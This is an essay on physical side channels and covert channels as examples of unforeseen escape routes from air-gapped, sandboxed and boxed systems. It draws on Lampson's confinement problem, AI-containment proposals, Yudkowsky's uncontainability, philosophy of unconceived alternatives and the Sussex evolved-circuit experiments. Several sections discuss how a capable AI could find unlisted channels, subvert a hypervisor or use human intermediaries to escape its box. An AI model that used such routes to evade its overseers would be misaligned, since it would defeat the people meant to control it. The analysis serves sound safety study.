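# Physical side channels as examples of escape routes nobody foresaw

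## Isolated systems and the argument from surprising channels

An isolated system is a computer or program that its designers intend to affect the outside world, or send information to it, only through channels they have permitted. Examples include a records server with no network connection and a small program that a web browser runs without giving it access to the user's files. The idea also appears in debates about artificial intelligence, where the isolated system would be an AI so capable that its makers want its answers but don't want to let it act freely in the world.

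People often cite physical side channels to show that nobody can list every way out of an isolated system. Researchers have made computers with no network connection leak data by radio, sound and heat. Bits in memory chips have changed without any program writing to them. Automated searches for circuit designs have produced circuits that relied on physical effects their makers had ignored. People disagree about how much these cases show.

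### Air gaps, sandboxes and boxed AIs

Organisations isolate computers to protect secrets and keep out intruders. *What is an air gap?*, an IBM page by Flinders and Smalley, gives as examples military secrets, financial data, and the systems that control water storage, nuclear power and aviation. A newer reason appears in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The study is about a hypothetical international agreement under which inspectors read the traffic on a data centre's cables to check what the chips are doing. The check is of little use if data can leave by another path.

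The best-known form of isolation is the air gap, which is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer and others. Data can still cross an air gap. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Its definition requires that the machines have no physical connection and that data move between them only by hand, under human control. It doesn't mention wireless links, though the second condition seems to exclude them. People were still adjusting the wording in 2022. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a message on an industry mailing list in which Ben Wilson offered several alternatives, one of which simply added the words "or wirelessly".

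A sandbox uses software to confine a program. The program runs on an ordinary machine, perhaps one with a full internet connection, but a supervising program lets it use only certain resources. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives the Java applet as an example, a small program that usually has no access to the file system or the network. The entry also covers a heavier version, in which several complete operating systems share one computer and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Unlike an air gap, which is a physical separation, a sandbox is code that runs on the same chips as the program it confines.

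To "box" an AI is to put barriers of this sort around it. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how sceptics pictured this some fifteen years earlier. The AI would sit in a physical and digital box and reach the world only by talking to trained, suspicious gatekeepers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets two requirements for such a box. The AGI must not tamper with its environment without authorisation, and the testers' observations of it must keep their integrity, so a box has also failed if the AI stays inside but corrupts the test results.

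*If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI would be safe if its computers were buried under a dozen metres of concrete and nobody were allowed near them, but it would also be useless. Any isolated system worth building has a permitted channel, and the page's main objection concerns that channel. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have devised. She must take many steps she doesn't understand, so in effect she becomes the AI's arms and legs.

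That objection concerns the channel everyone knows about, while the argument from surprising channels concerns those that nobody permitted or blocked because nobody had thought of them. A person could accept either argument and reject the other.

The boxed AI no longer describes common practice because, according to the same page, developers now connect their models to the internet and let them run code. Researchers still propose designs for boxes, however. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. The paper warns that such a model might study the hypervisor, or the hardware beneath it, and later use what it learned to subvert them. It therefore recommends designing the processors, memory, network cards and storage together with the software, partly to prevent leakage through side channels.

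### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) raised the underlying question before any of these proposals, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program, which he called the service. The customer wants the program's output but doesn't want its owner to learn the data. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from files the customer never offered, but they can't stop it from passing on the data it needs for the job. If the service does the job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he required that any program, once confined, be unable to leak.

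Lampson then listed ways a program might leak data. The obvious ones are for the service to remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message. A less obvious one is the bill for the service, which the owner has to see, so the amount charged can encode information. Restricting the form of the bill can cut this to a few bits or tens of bits, but he noted that getting to zero takes "more far-reaching measures". Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so a program can also convey information by having a file open or closed at a given moment. Finally, a program can signal through the load it puts on the machine, since working hard slows other programs down.

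The simplest solution would be to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and dismissed it as impractical. A program that reads a file or shares the processor depends on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and the leaks through locks and load both work through it. He settled for a supervisor that the customer trusts and that guards against all leaks. To build one, he wrote, "It is necessary to enumerate them all and then to block each one."

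He then conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He thought the number of channels was surprisingly large, though certainly not infinite, and he treated his examples as a sufficient list for his argument because they included every channel he had been able to think of. In the acknowledgements, he credited the two subtlest entries, the locks and the load, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

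To limit leaks through the bill and the system load, Lampson proposed that the customer specify in advance what the service may put into each, and that the supervisor enforce those limits. The supervisor might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity so that the visible load matched the specification. Where this took too many resources, one could accept some leakage and cap its rate. MIRI made the same trade-off in a study half a century later. It accepted a few kilobits per second of covert traffic out of a data centre, because at five kilobits per second it would take more than three years to extract the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of a model with 70 billion parameters.

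Lampson's list does not include radio, sound or heat. He had asked a narrower question, about how one program could leak information to another inside a shared computer.

### Side channels and covert channels

Lampson used the name covert channel for a path not intended for information transfer, such as a program's effect on the load of the machine. A confined program can compute heavily for a moment to send a one and idle to send a zero. A second program on the same machine can recover the message by measuring how fast its own work runs. Other activity on the machine adds noise, but Lampson pointed out that with a suitable code, any nonzero effect is enough to send the message reliably, though more slowly.

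NIST defines a *covert channel* as joining "two cooperating entities". This condition is implicit in the example, where somebody inside the system is trying to send information out.

A side channel can leak information even when nobody inside the system is trying to send it. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret from features of a computation that are not part of its function, such as its running time, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Lecture slides from MIT give the example of a password check that compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Every wrong guess gets the same error message, but a guess that starts correctly takes very slightly longer to fail. A password of eight lower-case letters has 26⁸ possibilities, about 209 billion, but a person who could measure the delay perfectly would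 need at most 26 × 8 = 208 tries, because they could work out each letter separately. The program's author never meant to reveal anything about partly correct guesses, and the leak does not appear in a description of what the program computes.

The slides also sort channels by what an attacker can observe. Measuring power, electromagnetic waves or sound requires equipment and therefore physical access, while response time may be observable over the internet.

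The same physical effect can leak information unintentionally or be used to send it deliberately. If a processor draws more current for some operations than for others, an eavesdropper may learn a secret key from a program that is running normally, and a hostile program may vary the current to send a message. For a boxed AI, deliberate signaling is usually the greater concern, since the AI itself might be the sender. Writers often use "side channel" for both, and even for physical faults that carry no message.

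### Three directions

The famous cases differ in what crosses the barrier and which way it goes, and people often run them together.

In some cases, a signal gets out of the isolated system, as when computers leaked data by radio, sound or heat. The receiver is outside and can use any instrument, such as a sensitive microphone or an antenna. This is a large advantage because almost everything a computer does disturbs its surroundings a little.

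In other cases, a signal gets in, and the system responds to something its designers thought they had shut out or had never considered. One of the circuits produced by automated search turned out to be picking up radio waves from nearby equipment. A program in a sandbox is in a worse position than that circuit because it has no antenna. Apart from the inputs people give it, it can learn about the outside only from irregularities in how it runs, such as how long a step takes.

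Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, is different again because nothing has to leave the machine. Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, which may belong to another program. The fault crosses a boundary between programs that exists only in the digital model, which describes a computer as exact ones and zeros and leaves out voltage, heat, radiation and the closeness of parts. In that model, memory changes only when a program writes to it, and a sandbox that forbids a program to write somewhere depends on this being true.

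An example of one kind isn't automatically an example of another. A flipped bit does not by itself carry a message across an air gap, nor does a faint radio leak give a sandboxed program control over neighbouring programs.

### The argument, and the trouble with telling it

All three kinds of crossing are escape routes in a broad sense, meaning causal paths by which an isolated system affects or informs something its designers meant to cut it off from.

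1. Designers build a barrier against the channels they know about.
2. Designers of earlier barriers did the same, and signals or faults crossed those barriers by channels that were not on the designers' lists.
3. So the list behind a present-day barrier is probably incomplete too.

The argument concludes only that the list of known channels is incomplete. It doesn't identify the missing channel or imply that anyone will find it. When people apply the argument to a boxed AI, they usually add the premise that a sufficiently capable AI would search for missing channels and be better at finding them than the people who built the box.

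Step 2 needs examples, but readers draw different lessons from them. Someone who hears that a computer leaked data through its loudspeaker can remove the loudspeaker, and someone who hears about a leak by radio can put the machine in a metal enclosure. Each story then adds one channel and its countermeasure to a checklist, and the listener may feel safe again. The storyteller usually meant to teach the general lesson that the list is probably incomplete, even after each addition.

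Both responses appear in Lampson's treatment of the file locks. If someone tries to write to a file that the confined program is reading, his fix is for the supervisor to make a copy for the program to continue reading. The writer then can't tell that anyone had the file open, which closes that particular leak. Lampson then adds that the main difficulty, which the locks illustrate, is to identify all the kinds of storage the supervisor provides. A hurried reader can remember the fix and miss this difficulty. Leaving out the example would not obviously help, since a warning about channels nobody has thought of gives a sceptic very little evidence without one.

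## What it means to call a route unforeseen or unforeseeable

An escape route is unforeseen if a given person or group had not thought of it at a given time. It is unforeseeable if, with the knowledge they had, they could not have thought of it or recognised it as workable. People who retell the stories of leaking computers and flipped bits often use the two words interchangeably. Designers who missed a foreseeable route should have looked harder, but looking harder would not have helped if the route was beyond their knowledge.

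### Unforeseen by whom, when and in what detail

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) discusses a man who commissions a house without foreseeing that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who had missed this possibility with his own home. A clerk in the planning office could presumably have warned him. Lampson had such help with his list of leaks, and owed its two subtlest entries to a colleague.

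Two people can also each be unaware of something the other knows. *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of formal work on the subject, gives the example of a firm's owner and a person who wants to buy the firm. Only the owner has thought of a lawsuit that might cut the firm's value by $20 a share, and only the buyer has thought of an innovation that might add $20 a share. An outsider may likewise be able to name what is missing from a list when the person who wrote it can't.

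What people can foresee also changes with time. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, points out that Julius Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten. He was intelligent enough, but nobody in his day had the concept.

Whether a route counts as unforeseen depends just as much on how specifically it is described, though people notice this less. Suppose a designer has read Lampson and blocked signalling through the load on the processor. A program then leaks data through the queue for a shared printer, which one program can lengthen and another can inspect. The route was unforeseen if it is described as a leak through the printer queue, but Lampson's paper covered it if it is described as a leak through something two programs share. Almost any event is unforeseen if the description is detailed enough. Hardly any is if the description can be as vague as "something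 physical will get out", which covers radio, sound and heat but would have helped nobody. It is fair to judge designers by roughly the vaguest description they could have acted on. This designer could have checked everything the two programs shared, so the leak through the printer queue was foreseeable.

### Four grades of surprise

Surprises differ in how much the surprised person would have needed in order to see them coming. Four grades cover most cases.

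1. **A new instance of a principle the designer knew.** The printer queue is one. The designer had the idea and failed to apply it everywhere.
2. **Something specialists knew and the designer did not.** Hart's driveway belongs here, because the rule existed and he could have asked about it.
3. **Something nobody had conceived but anyone could grasp once told.** Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years before their paper who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She had not foreseen such a disease, but she knew about infections and would have followed an explanation.
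4. **Something an observer would not recognise as workable even when shown it, for want of background facts.** The standard example is an air conditioner in the eleventh century.

Rescher calls ignorance culpable when the information is available and people make too little effort to get it. He expects more effort when more is at stake, though he thinks it would be absurd to blame the travel agent who booked passengers on the Titanic. By this standard, a person guarding military secrets has little excuse for surprises of the first two grades. They have a better excuse if the specialists keep their knowledge secret, but somebody had still foreseen the route.

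Most disputes over the word "unforeseeable" will concern grade 3, where nobody had thought of the route but everything needed to work it out was available, and a cleverer or more patient person might have done so. "Could have thought of it" is vague here. Grade 4 is clearer. *What Science Cannot Know*, a First Things magazine article about another of Rescher's discussions, quotes him on discoveries that earlier scientists "could not even have understood, because the requisite concepts were simply not available". Rescher adds that forecasters of science are biased towards the normal, because real novelty often looks bizarre. Someone who saw a grade 4 route in advance might therefore examine it and dismiss it.

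### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

The air conditioner example comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind and can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play, but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

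However, every move the program makes is legal and the novice knows the rules, so each surprise is only a grade 1 surprise, a new instance of something familiar. Yudkowsky also notes that a system that is less capable overall can be just as hard to predict if it searches a part of the space of options that people handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

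How much an agent can surprise people also depends on the domain it acts in. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if its options are too many and too irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let people easily set absolute limits on what can happen there. He sketched a spectrum that starts with tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, then moves through logical chess, logical Go, tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain and the internet to the real world at large.

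Real tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because a computer that plays it is also a physical object. In logical tic-tac-toe, a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. In the real game, Yudkowsky imagines a computer that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent. The rules of the game rule this out only by not describing the part of the world where it would happen, which is also how the digital model of a computer rules out a flipped bit.

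Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person might understand how running cold river water over nearby surfaces would help. But a sketch of an air conditioner would give them no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

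The example assumes that nobody runs the machine or explains it. A demonstration would show that it worked, and a patient teacher could eventually teach the physics, so the obstacle is a lack of facts rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky leaves open whether there are also strategies that humans couldn't understand even after watching them succeed, just as a chimpanzee presumably would never understand the air conditioner.

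Plain uncontainability is compatible with all four grades, but strong uncontainability requires grade 4, so going from plain to strong takes a separate argument. Showing that an AI would make moves its makers hadn't anticipated doesn't show that the makers would fail to understand those moves if they saw them.

### How much is closed to us

Yudkowsky lists arguments for and against strong uncontainability. One argument in favour is that some domains are rich and only partly understood. Human psychology, for example, has many unknown pathways, and the ways people have already found to exploit it were often surprising. He also argues from history that people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although the two were biologically the same, and he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

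He contrasts these with domains whose rules people seem to know. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the dynamics of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He finds weaker evidence against undiscovered physics that allows faster-than-light travel in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations. Their absence would be even harder to explain if such travel were possible.

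The limit from chemistry is appealing because we can know that every recipe for gold will fail without having to think of each one. But the limit is only correct if it is stated with the right conditions. Nuclear reactions do turn one element into another, so Yudkowsky has to specify non-radioactive reagents, and an eleventh-century alchemist would not have known to add that condition. The induction from earlier eras is harder to weigh, because it depends on whether present-day physics is incomplete in ways that would matter to an isolated system.

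Yudkowsky claims more broadly that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all anyone knows, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. He concedes that not every entanglement is useful. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the moon, but he doesn't think an AI could isolate any controllable effect of that pull.

The arithmetic supports him. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the moon by about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, and throwing it ten metres towards the moon changes that acceleration by roughly five parts in a hundred million. Even if any nonzero effect can carry a message, as Lampson held, the effect is not an escape route if the message takes longer than anyone will wait.

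Yudkowsky also put a number on his claim, since "almost all" and "might be" are vague. He proposed that people should give at least a one-third probability to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of an oracle that can only report what is provable in standard set theory. He did not derive this number, and it applies to plain uncontainability, not the strong kind. He also asked whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident that a sandbox without rich output channels had contained an AI, but he did not choose between them.

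### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

In all four grades, what happened was not on the designer's list of possibilities. This makes it an unknown unknown, unlike a possibility that is on the list but uncertain, such as whether a familiar leak is strong enough for an eavesdropper to use. Philosophers of science and economists have separately developed versions of this idea.

Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than its rivals, but the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this is safe only if they have considered all the serious rivals. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he finds the same worry in John Stuart Mill, who thought there were probably a thousand more possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued that an experiment may rule out the theory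 that light consists of projectiles, but that this proves the wave theory only if light can't be anything else.

Mill and Duhem argued from what is possible, whereas Stanford argues from the history of science. Mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to its modern form. At each stage, he claims, the available evidence also supported the later theory, which nobody had yet conceived. He infers that present theories probably have such rivals too.

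Ruhmkorff requires an unconceived alternative to meet three conditions. The available evidence must confirm it at least as well as the best existing theory, it must be a scientifically serious competitor, and scientists must not have conceived of it. These conditions exclude easily invented examples, such as the hypothesis that a powerful deceiver arranges all our experiences. The argument about escape routes needs a similar restriction, or the pebble and the moon would count.

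When told that a theory may have rivals nobody has thought of, many philosophers reply, as Philip Kitcher did, that they will consider a rival once somebody produces it. People who offer to block any escape route that somebody can show them are reasoning the same way. This policy is reasonable for scientists, who can keep using a theory until a better one arrives, but it works less well for a guard, because the prisoner may be the first to find the missing route.

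The comparison with Stanford's unconceived alternatives has limits. If one of those alternatives is true, the accepted theory is false even if nobody ever thinks of the alternative, but an unconceived escape route does no harm until something uses it. Stanford also grants that people can usually think of all the relevant alternatives in everyday life, so reasoning by elimination works well enough there. The dispute about isolated systems is partly over whether they resemble everyday life or fundamental physics in this respect.

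### How economists model unawareness

Economists have tried to describe a person whose list is incomplete. Schipper defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information. Someone who wonders whether the city will allow the driveway lacks information, whereas Hart had never thought of the question.

The usual model of knowledge begins with a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. People know an event if it holds in every state they consider possible. Dekel and colleagues argued that unawareness doesn't fit this model. They asked for three properties that seem hard to deny. If people are unaware of an event, then:

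- they don't know that it has happened, and they don't know that they don't know;
- they don't know that they are unaware of it;
- they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose Hart is unaware that the city might forbid his driveway, and call this unawareness U. By the last property, he is also unaware of U. By the first property, applied to U, he doesn't know that he doesn't know U. But by the second, he never knows U in any state, so "Hart doesn't know U" is true in every state. That makes it a tautology, like "it is raining or it isn't", and people in the model know every tautology. Hart therefore knows that he doesn't know U, which contradicts what the first property implied. So he can't be unaware of anything.

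Dekel and colleagues also tried a different assumption, that people who know one thing know whatever follows from it. This worked no better, because anyone unaware of even one thing then knew nothing at all.

They traced the problem to using the same states for both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own. Someone who has missed a possibility must have less complete descriptions than the analyst. The fix they sketched lets a statement be neither true nor false in the states a person imagines. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the proof's conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends the ordinary model for two of them.

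The two kinds of description are easy to confuse outside economics. A security team that lists five channels and gives them probabilities adding up to 100% has treated its list as if it contained every possible channel.

The team could instead leave room for what it has missed. Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that people can know they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) builds this into a theory of choice by adding an outcome, x, that means "none of the above". In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two drugs, each with two known outcomes, success and failure. That gives four combinations, and adding x makes nine. In five of the nine, at least one drug has an effect that nobody can yet describe. The patient can give those five a probability, and can dread them or look forward to them, without knowing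 what x is or whether it exists.

Karni and Vierø also find that a discovery can either reduce or increase this sense of ignorance. When explorers found new regions of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. When scientists discovered atoms or the structure of DNA, they settled some old questions but also learned that there was more to find out than they had supposed. A designer who learns of a new side channel has to decide which kind of discovery it resembles. The designer can be a little more confident after each discovery if side channels are like regions of the Earth, but should be less confident if the new channel reveals a class of physical effects that nobody had considered.

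### Why nobody can produce a specimen

Nobody can give an example of an escape route that no one has thought of, because describing one requires thinking of it. Rescher makes the general point that people can know there are facts nobody knows, but can't give an example, because they would have to know that it was a fact. He compares this to knowing that someone is in the Library of Congress without knowing who.

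Schwarz, in *Examples of Unknown and Unknowable Truths*, objects that one can give an example by describing it. Either the number of coins in his pocket is even or it isn't, and whichever of those two sentences is true is an unknown truth. He is right that this picks one out. Someone could likewise describe "the first escape route that anyone discovers after today". But the description doesn't show that there will be such a route, and no engineer could block the route from the description alone. The coins are also an easier case, because we can already state both candidates.

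A theorem known as Fitch's paradox shows why nobody can identify a particular route as one that nobody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* states that if p is a truth that is never known, then nobody can know that p is a truth that is never known. The theorem doesn't rule out knowing p itself. Somebody may discover a given route tomorrow, but it will then no longer be an example of a route nobody knows. This is as true of a printer queue that everyone has overlooked as of a route that would baffle the best physicists alive. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence that the remaining routes are exotic or that there are none.

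Any example people can give is a route that others once missed and somebody later found. It may be evidence that undiscovered routes remain, but it can't be one of them. Hindsight also makes the route look easier to find than it was, because once listeners understand the trick, it seems to them that anyone could have. An air conditioner is a grade 4 surprise only to people who don't know the physics, and everyone who hears the example today has at least heard of air conditioners. Grading a real case therefore requires finding out what people knew at the time, including people the designers never thought to ask.

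## Evolved circuits that used unintended physics

Stories about automated searches that used physics their designers ignored usually come from two experiments at the University of Sussex. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told two tones apart, and a few years later Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve oscillators also produced some radio receivers. Both are good cases for judging what was foreseen, because the Sussex researchers published much of what they expected before they got the surprising results.

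### How hardware evolution works

Both experiments used hardware evolution, which designs circuits by automated trial and error on a real device. A computer can rearrange the device's internal connections in a moment, and a string of ones and zeros specifies each arrangement. A run goes like this:

1. The computer generates a population of random strings.
2. It sets up the device according to one string, so that a real circuit now exists on the bench.
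3. It measures the circuit's output, with a test signal at the input if the task needs one, and turns the measurement into a score.
4. Once every string has a score, it picks parents, favouring the high scorers, splices pairs of them together and flips a few bits at random.
5. The offspring become the next generation, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of generations.

The score depends only on what the circuit does, so a tangled design that no engineer would draw scores higher than a tidy one if its output is slightly closer to the target.

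Other researchers test their candidates in simulation and build only the best one. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, pointed out that simulators model only a small part of semiconductor physics and assume people will use the components in conventional ways. He wrote that a circuit on real hardware can also use small differences in the speed of its gates, how close two components are, or fluctuations on the power lines.

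Engineers normally try to keep such effects out. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, explained that designing with all of a chip's physics would mean solving equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at once. So engineers split a system into parts, restrict how the parts may affect each other, and treat each part as a simple unit. Digital design relies heavily on such restrictions. Transistors can sit at any voltage between fully on and fully off, but the design rules give them time to settle at one or the other before anything reads them.

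Thompson wanted to see what a search would find without these restrictions. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) had already argued for dropping them, but warned of drawbacks, including a very large number of trials and possible trouble with noise and hardware faults.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a user can rewire by loading bits into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and he limited the search to a 10 × 10 corner, which 1,800 bits configured. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

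Thompson gave the circuit neither a clock nor a resistor-capacitor circuit to time the input, though either would have made the task easy. A signal passes through one cell in a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure times far longer than the delays of its parts. Many people thought this was impossible.

Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to correct this scoring rule before it worked. His measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so circuits that simply connected the input to the output got a small score, and a search could get stuck on them permanently. The run tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, about 250,000 trials in all, and took two to three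 weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The cells were no longer doing logic in the ordinary sense. Physically, a logic gate is a small group of transistors with a lot of amplification. The search had wired these groups together in ways that digital design forbids and kept whatever useful behaviour resulted.

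Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first removed from the diagram everything that had no connected path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next, he had a program fix cells at constant values, one at a time, and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells mattered, but they included a few he had removed from the first diagram. The output of one cell's logic went nowhere, yet fixing it at a constant value severely damaged the circuit's performance. Two working connections did run through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the cells with no connected path to the output affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

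He also tested how much the circuit depended on the conditions it had evolved in. He warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree range it had been exposed to during evolution, but outside that range the output began to flicker. When he loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

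### Ten transistors and a radio

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard, on which about 1,500 electronic switches could connect plug-in components in almost any pattern. In the experiment that led to the radio, the components were ten transistors, and the task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz. An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without capacitors.

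Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, described what happened. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and in preliminary runs a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded the strength of the output as well, even when the output was just noise. With frequencies in kilohertz, the rule was:

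score = A + k × (L ÷ H) × (25 − |25 − f|)

A is the amplitude of the output and k is a constant. f is the average of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, L is the lowest and H is the highest. The last bracket is largest when the average is 25 kHz, and L ÷ H is 1 when the frequency is perfectly steady. A circuit below 60 Hz scored only A. Layzell set that limit so that the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity wouldn't count as an oscillation.

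Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, which came within 1% of 25 kHz with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was only about 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

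The scoring rule explains why this worked. Because A rewarded any output, a circuit that amplified noise scored higher than one that did nothing. If the noise included a radio signal and the circuit amplified it past the 10 millivolts the frequency meter needed, the second half of the formula also added to the score. The signal had to look steady for only two milliseconds, and its source did not affect the score.

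A receiver also needs an aerial, and the copper tracks printed on the circuit board served as one. Radio waves produce a tiny voltage in any strip of metal, but the rest of the circuit normally drains it away. In the evolved radios, the tracks led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so very little current drained away and the transistors could amplify the voltage. Similarly, in many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board and fell again if that person was earthed.

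### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the failed simulation

Laboratory equipment had become part of one of Layzell's circuits before the radio. In his 1998 report he described evolving a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low and low when its input is high. One version worked almost perfectly even though it lacked the connection to the 0-volt line that it should have needed. It was connected to 0 volts through the oscilloscope he was using to observe it, and it stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation of the circuit worked once it included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope, so the explanation is fairly secure.

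Some of the evolved oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. The circuits didn't need the soldering iron, because they worked with it on or off once the computer had set them up again. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell thought the circuits depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. The disturbance from the mains when the iron was unplugged had apparently upset that condition.

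Even the ten successful oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The circuits didn't oscillate in simulation, even though Layzell included all the stray capacitance he expected the physical circuit to have. Bird and Layzell suspected the programmable switches, whose inner circuitry they couldn't probe.

### What the retellings get wrong

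The popular version comes from a New Scientist story, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002). Graham-Rowe wrote that the circuit had "cheated" by relaying a signal from a nearby computer. He described the radio as the winner of the search, but it was one of the failures, with a score that made it look like a success. He also left out the ten runs that had produced what Layzell wanted.

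ScienceBlog's *Sine o’ the times* also misplaces the aerial, putting it on "a nearby circuit board", although the tracks were on the board where the circuit was running. In their own later account, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues wrote "We achieved this" about the aerial, as if they had designed it. That was probably a slip in rewording the 2002 paper, since they credit the evolutionary process a few lines later.

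People often merge the two experiments into one story about a chip that turned itself into a radio. Thompson's discriminator was on a chip but received no radio signals, while the radio used separate transistors on a board. The discriminator also did exactly what Thompson asked of it, but in an odd way.

Some accounts describe Thompson's circuit as more fragile than he found it to be. Layzell, who worked in the same department, wrote in 1998 that it had failed to work on a different part of the same chip. Thompson reported only the 7% drop when the circuit was moved to another area.

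The radio was a receiver, which is the most important correction for isolated systems. The circuit took in a signal but sent nothing out, so it is not an example of a confined program sending a message out. If anything leaked, it was the ordinary PCs, which were giving off radio waves before the experiment began and would have done so without it.

### How surprising the circuits were

For Bird and Layzell, the radio was mostly a grade 1 surprise, a new instance of a principle they already knew. Layzell knew that a stray signal could look like an oscillation, so he had set the 60 Hz limit to block the one he had thought of, but this left higher frequencies open. He had watched an oscilloscope become part of a circuit years earlier, and Thompson had already seen a scoring rule reward useless circuits. Radio engineers already knew that PCs emit radio waves and that a long piece of metal can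 pick them up.

The soldering iron was an even less surprising kind of influence, since Layzell's 1998 report had named power-line fluctuations as something a circuit might use. Bird and Layzell pointed to an even earlier example of the general idea, a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate. Pask rewarded useful growth with more current, and in about half a day he had trained the threads to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although nobody had designed them to respond to sound.

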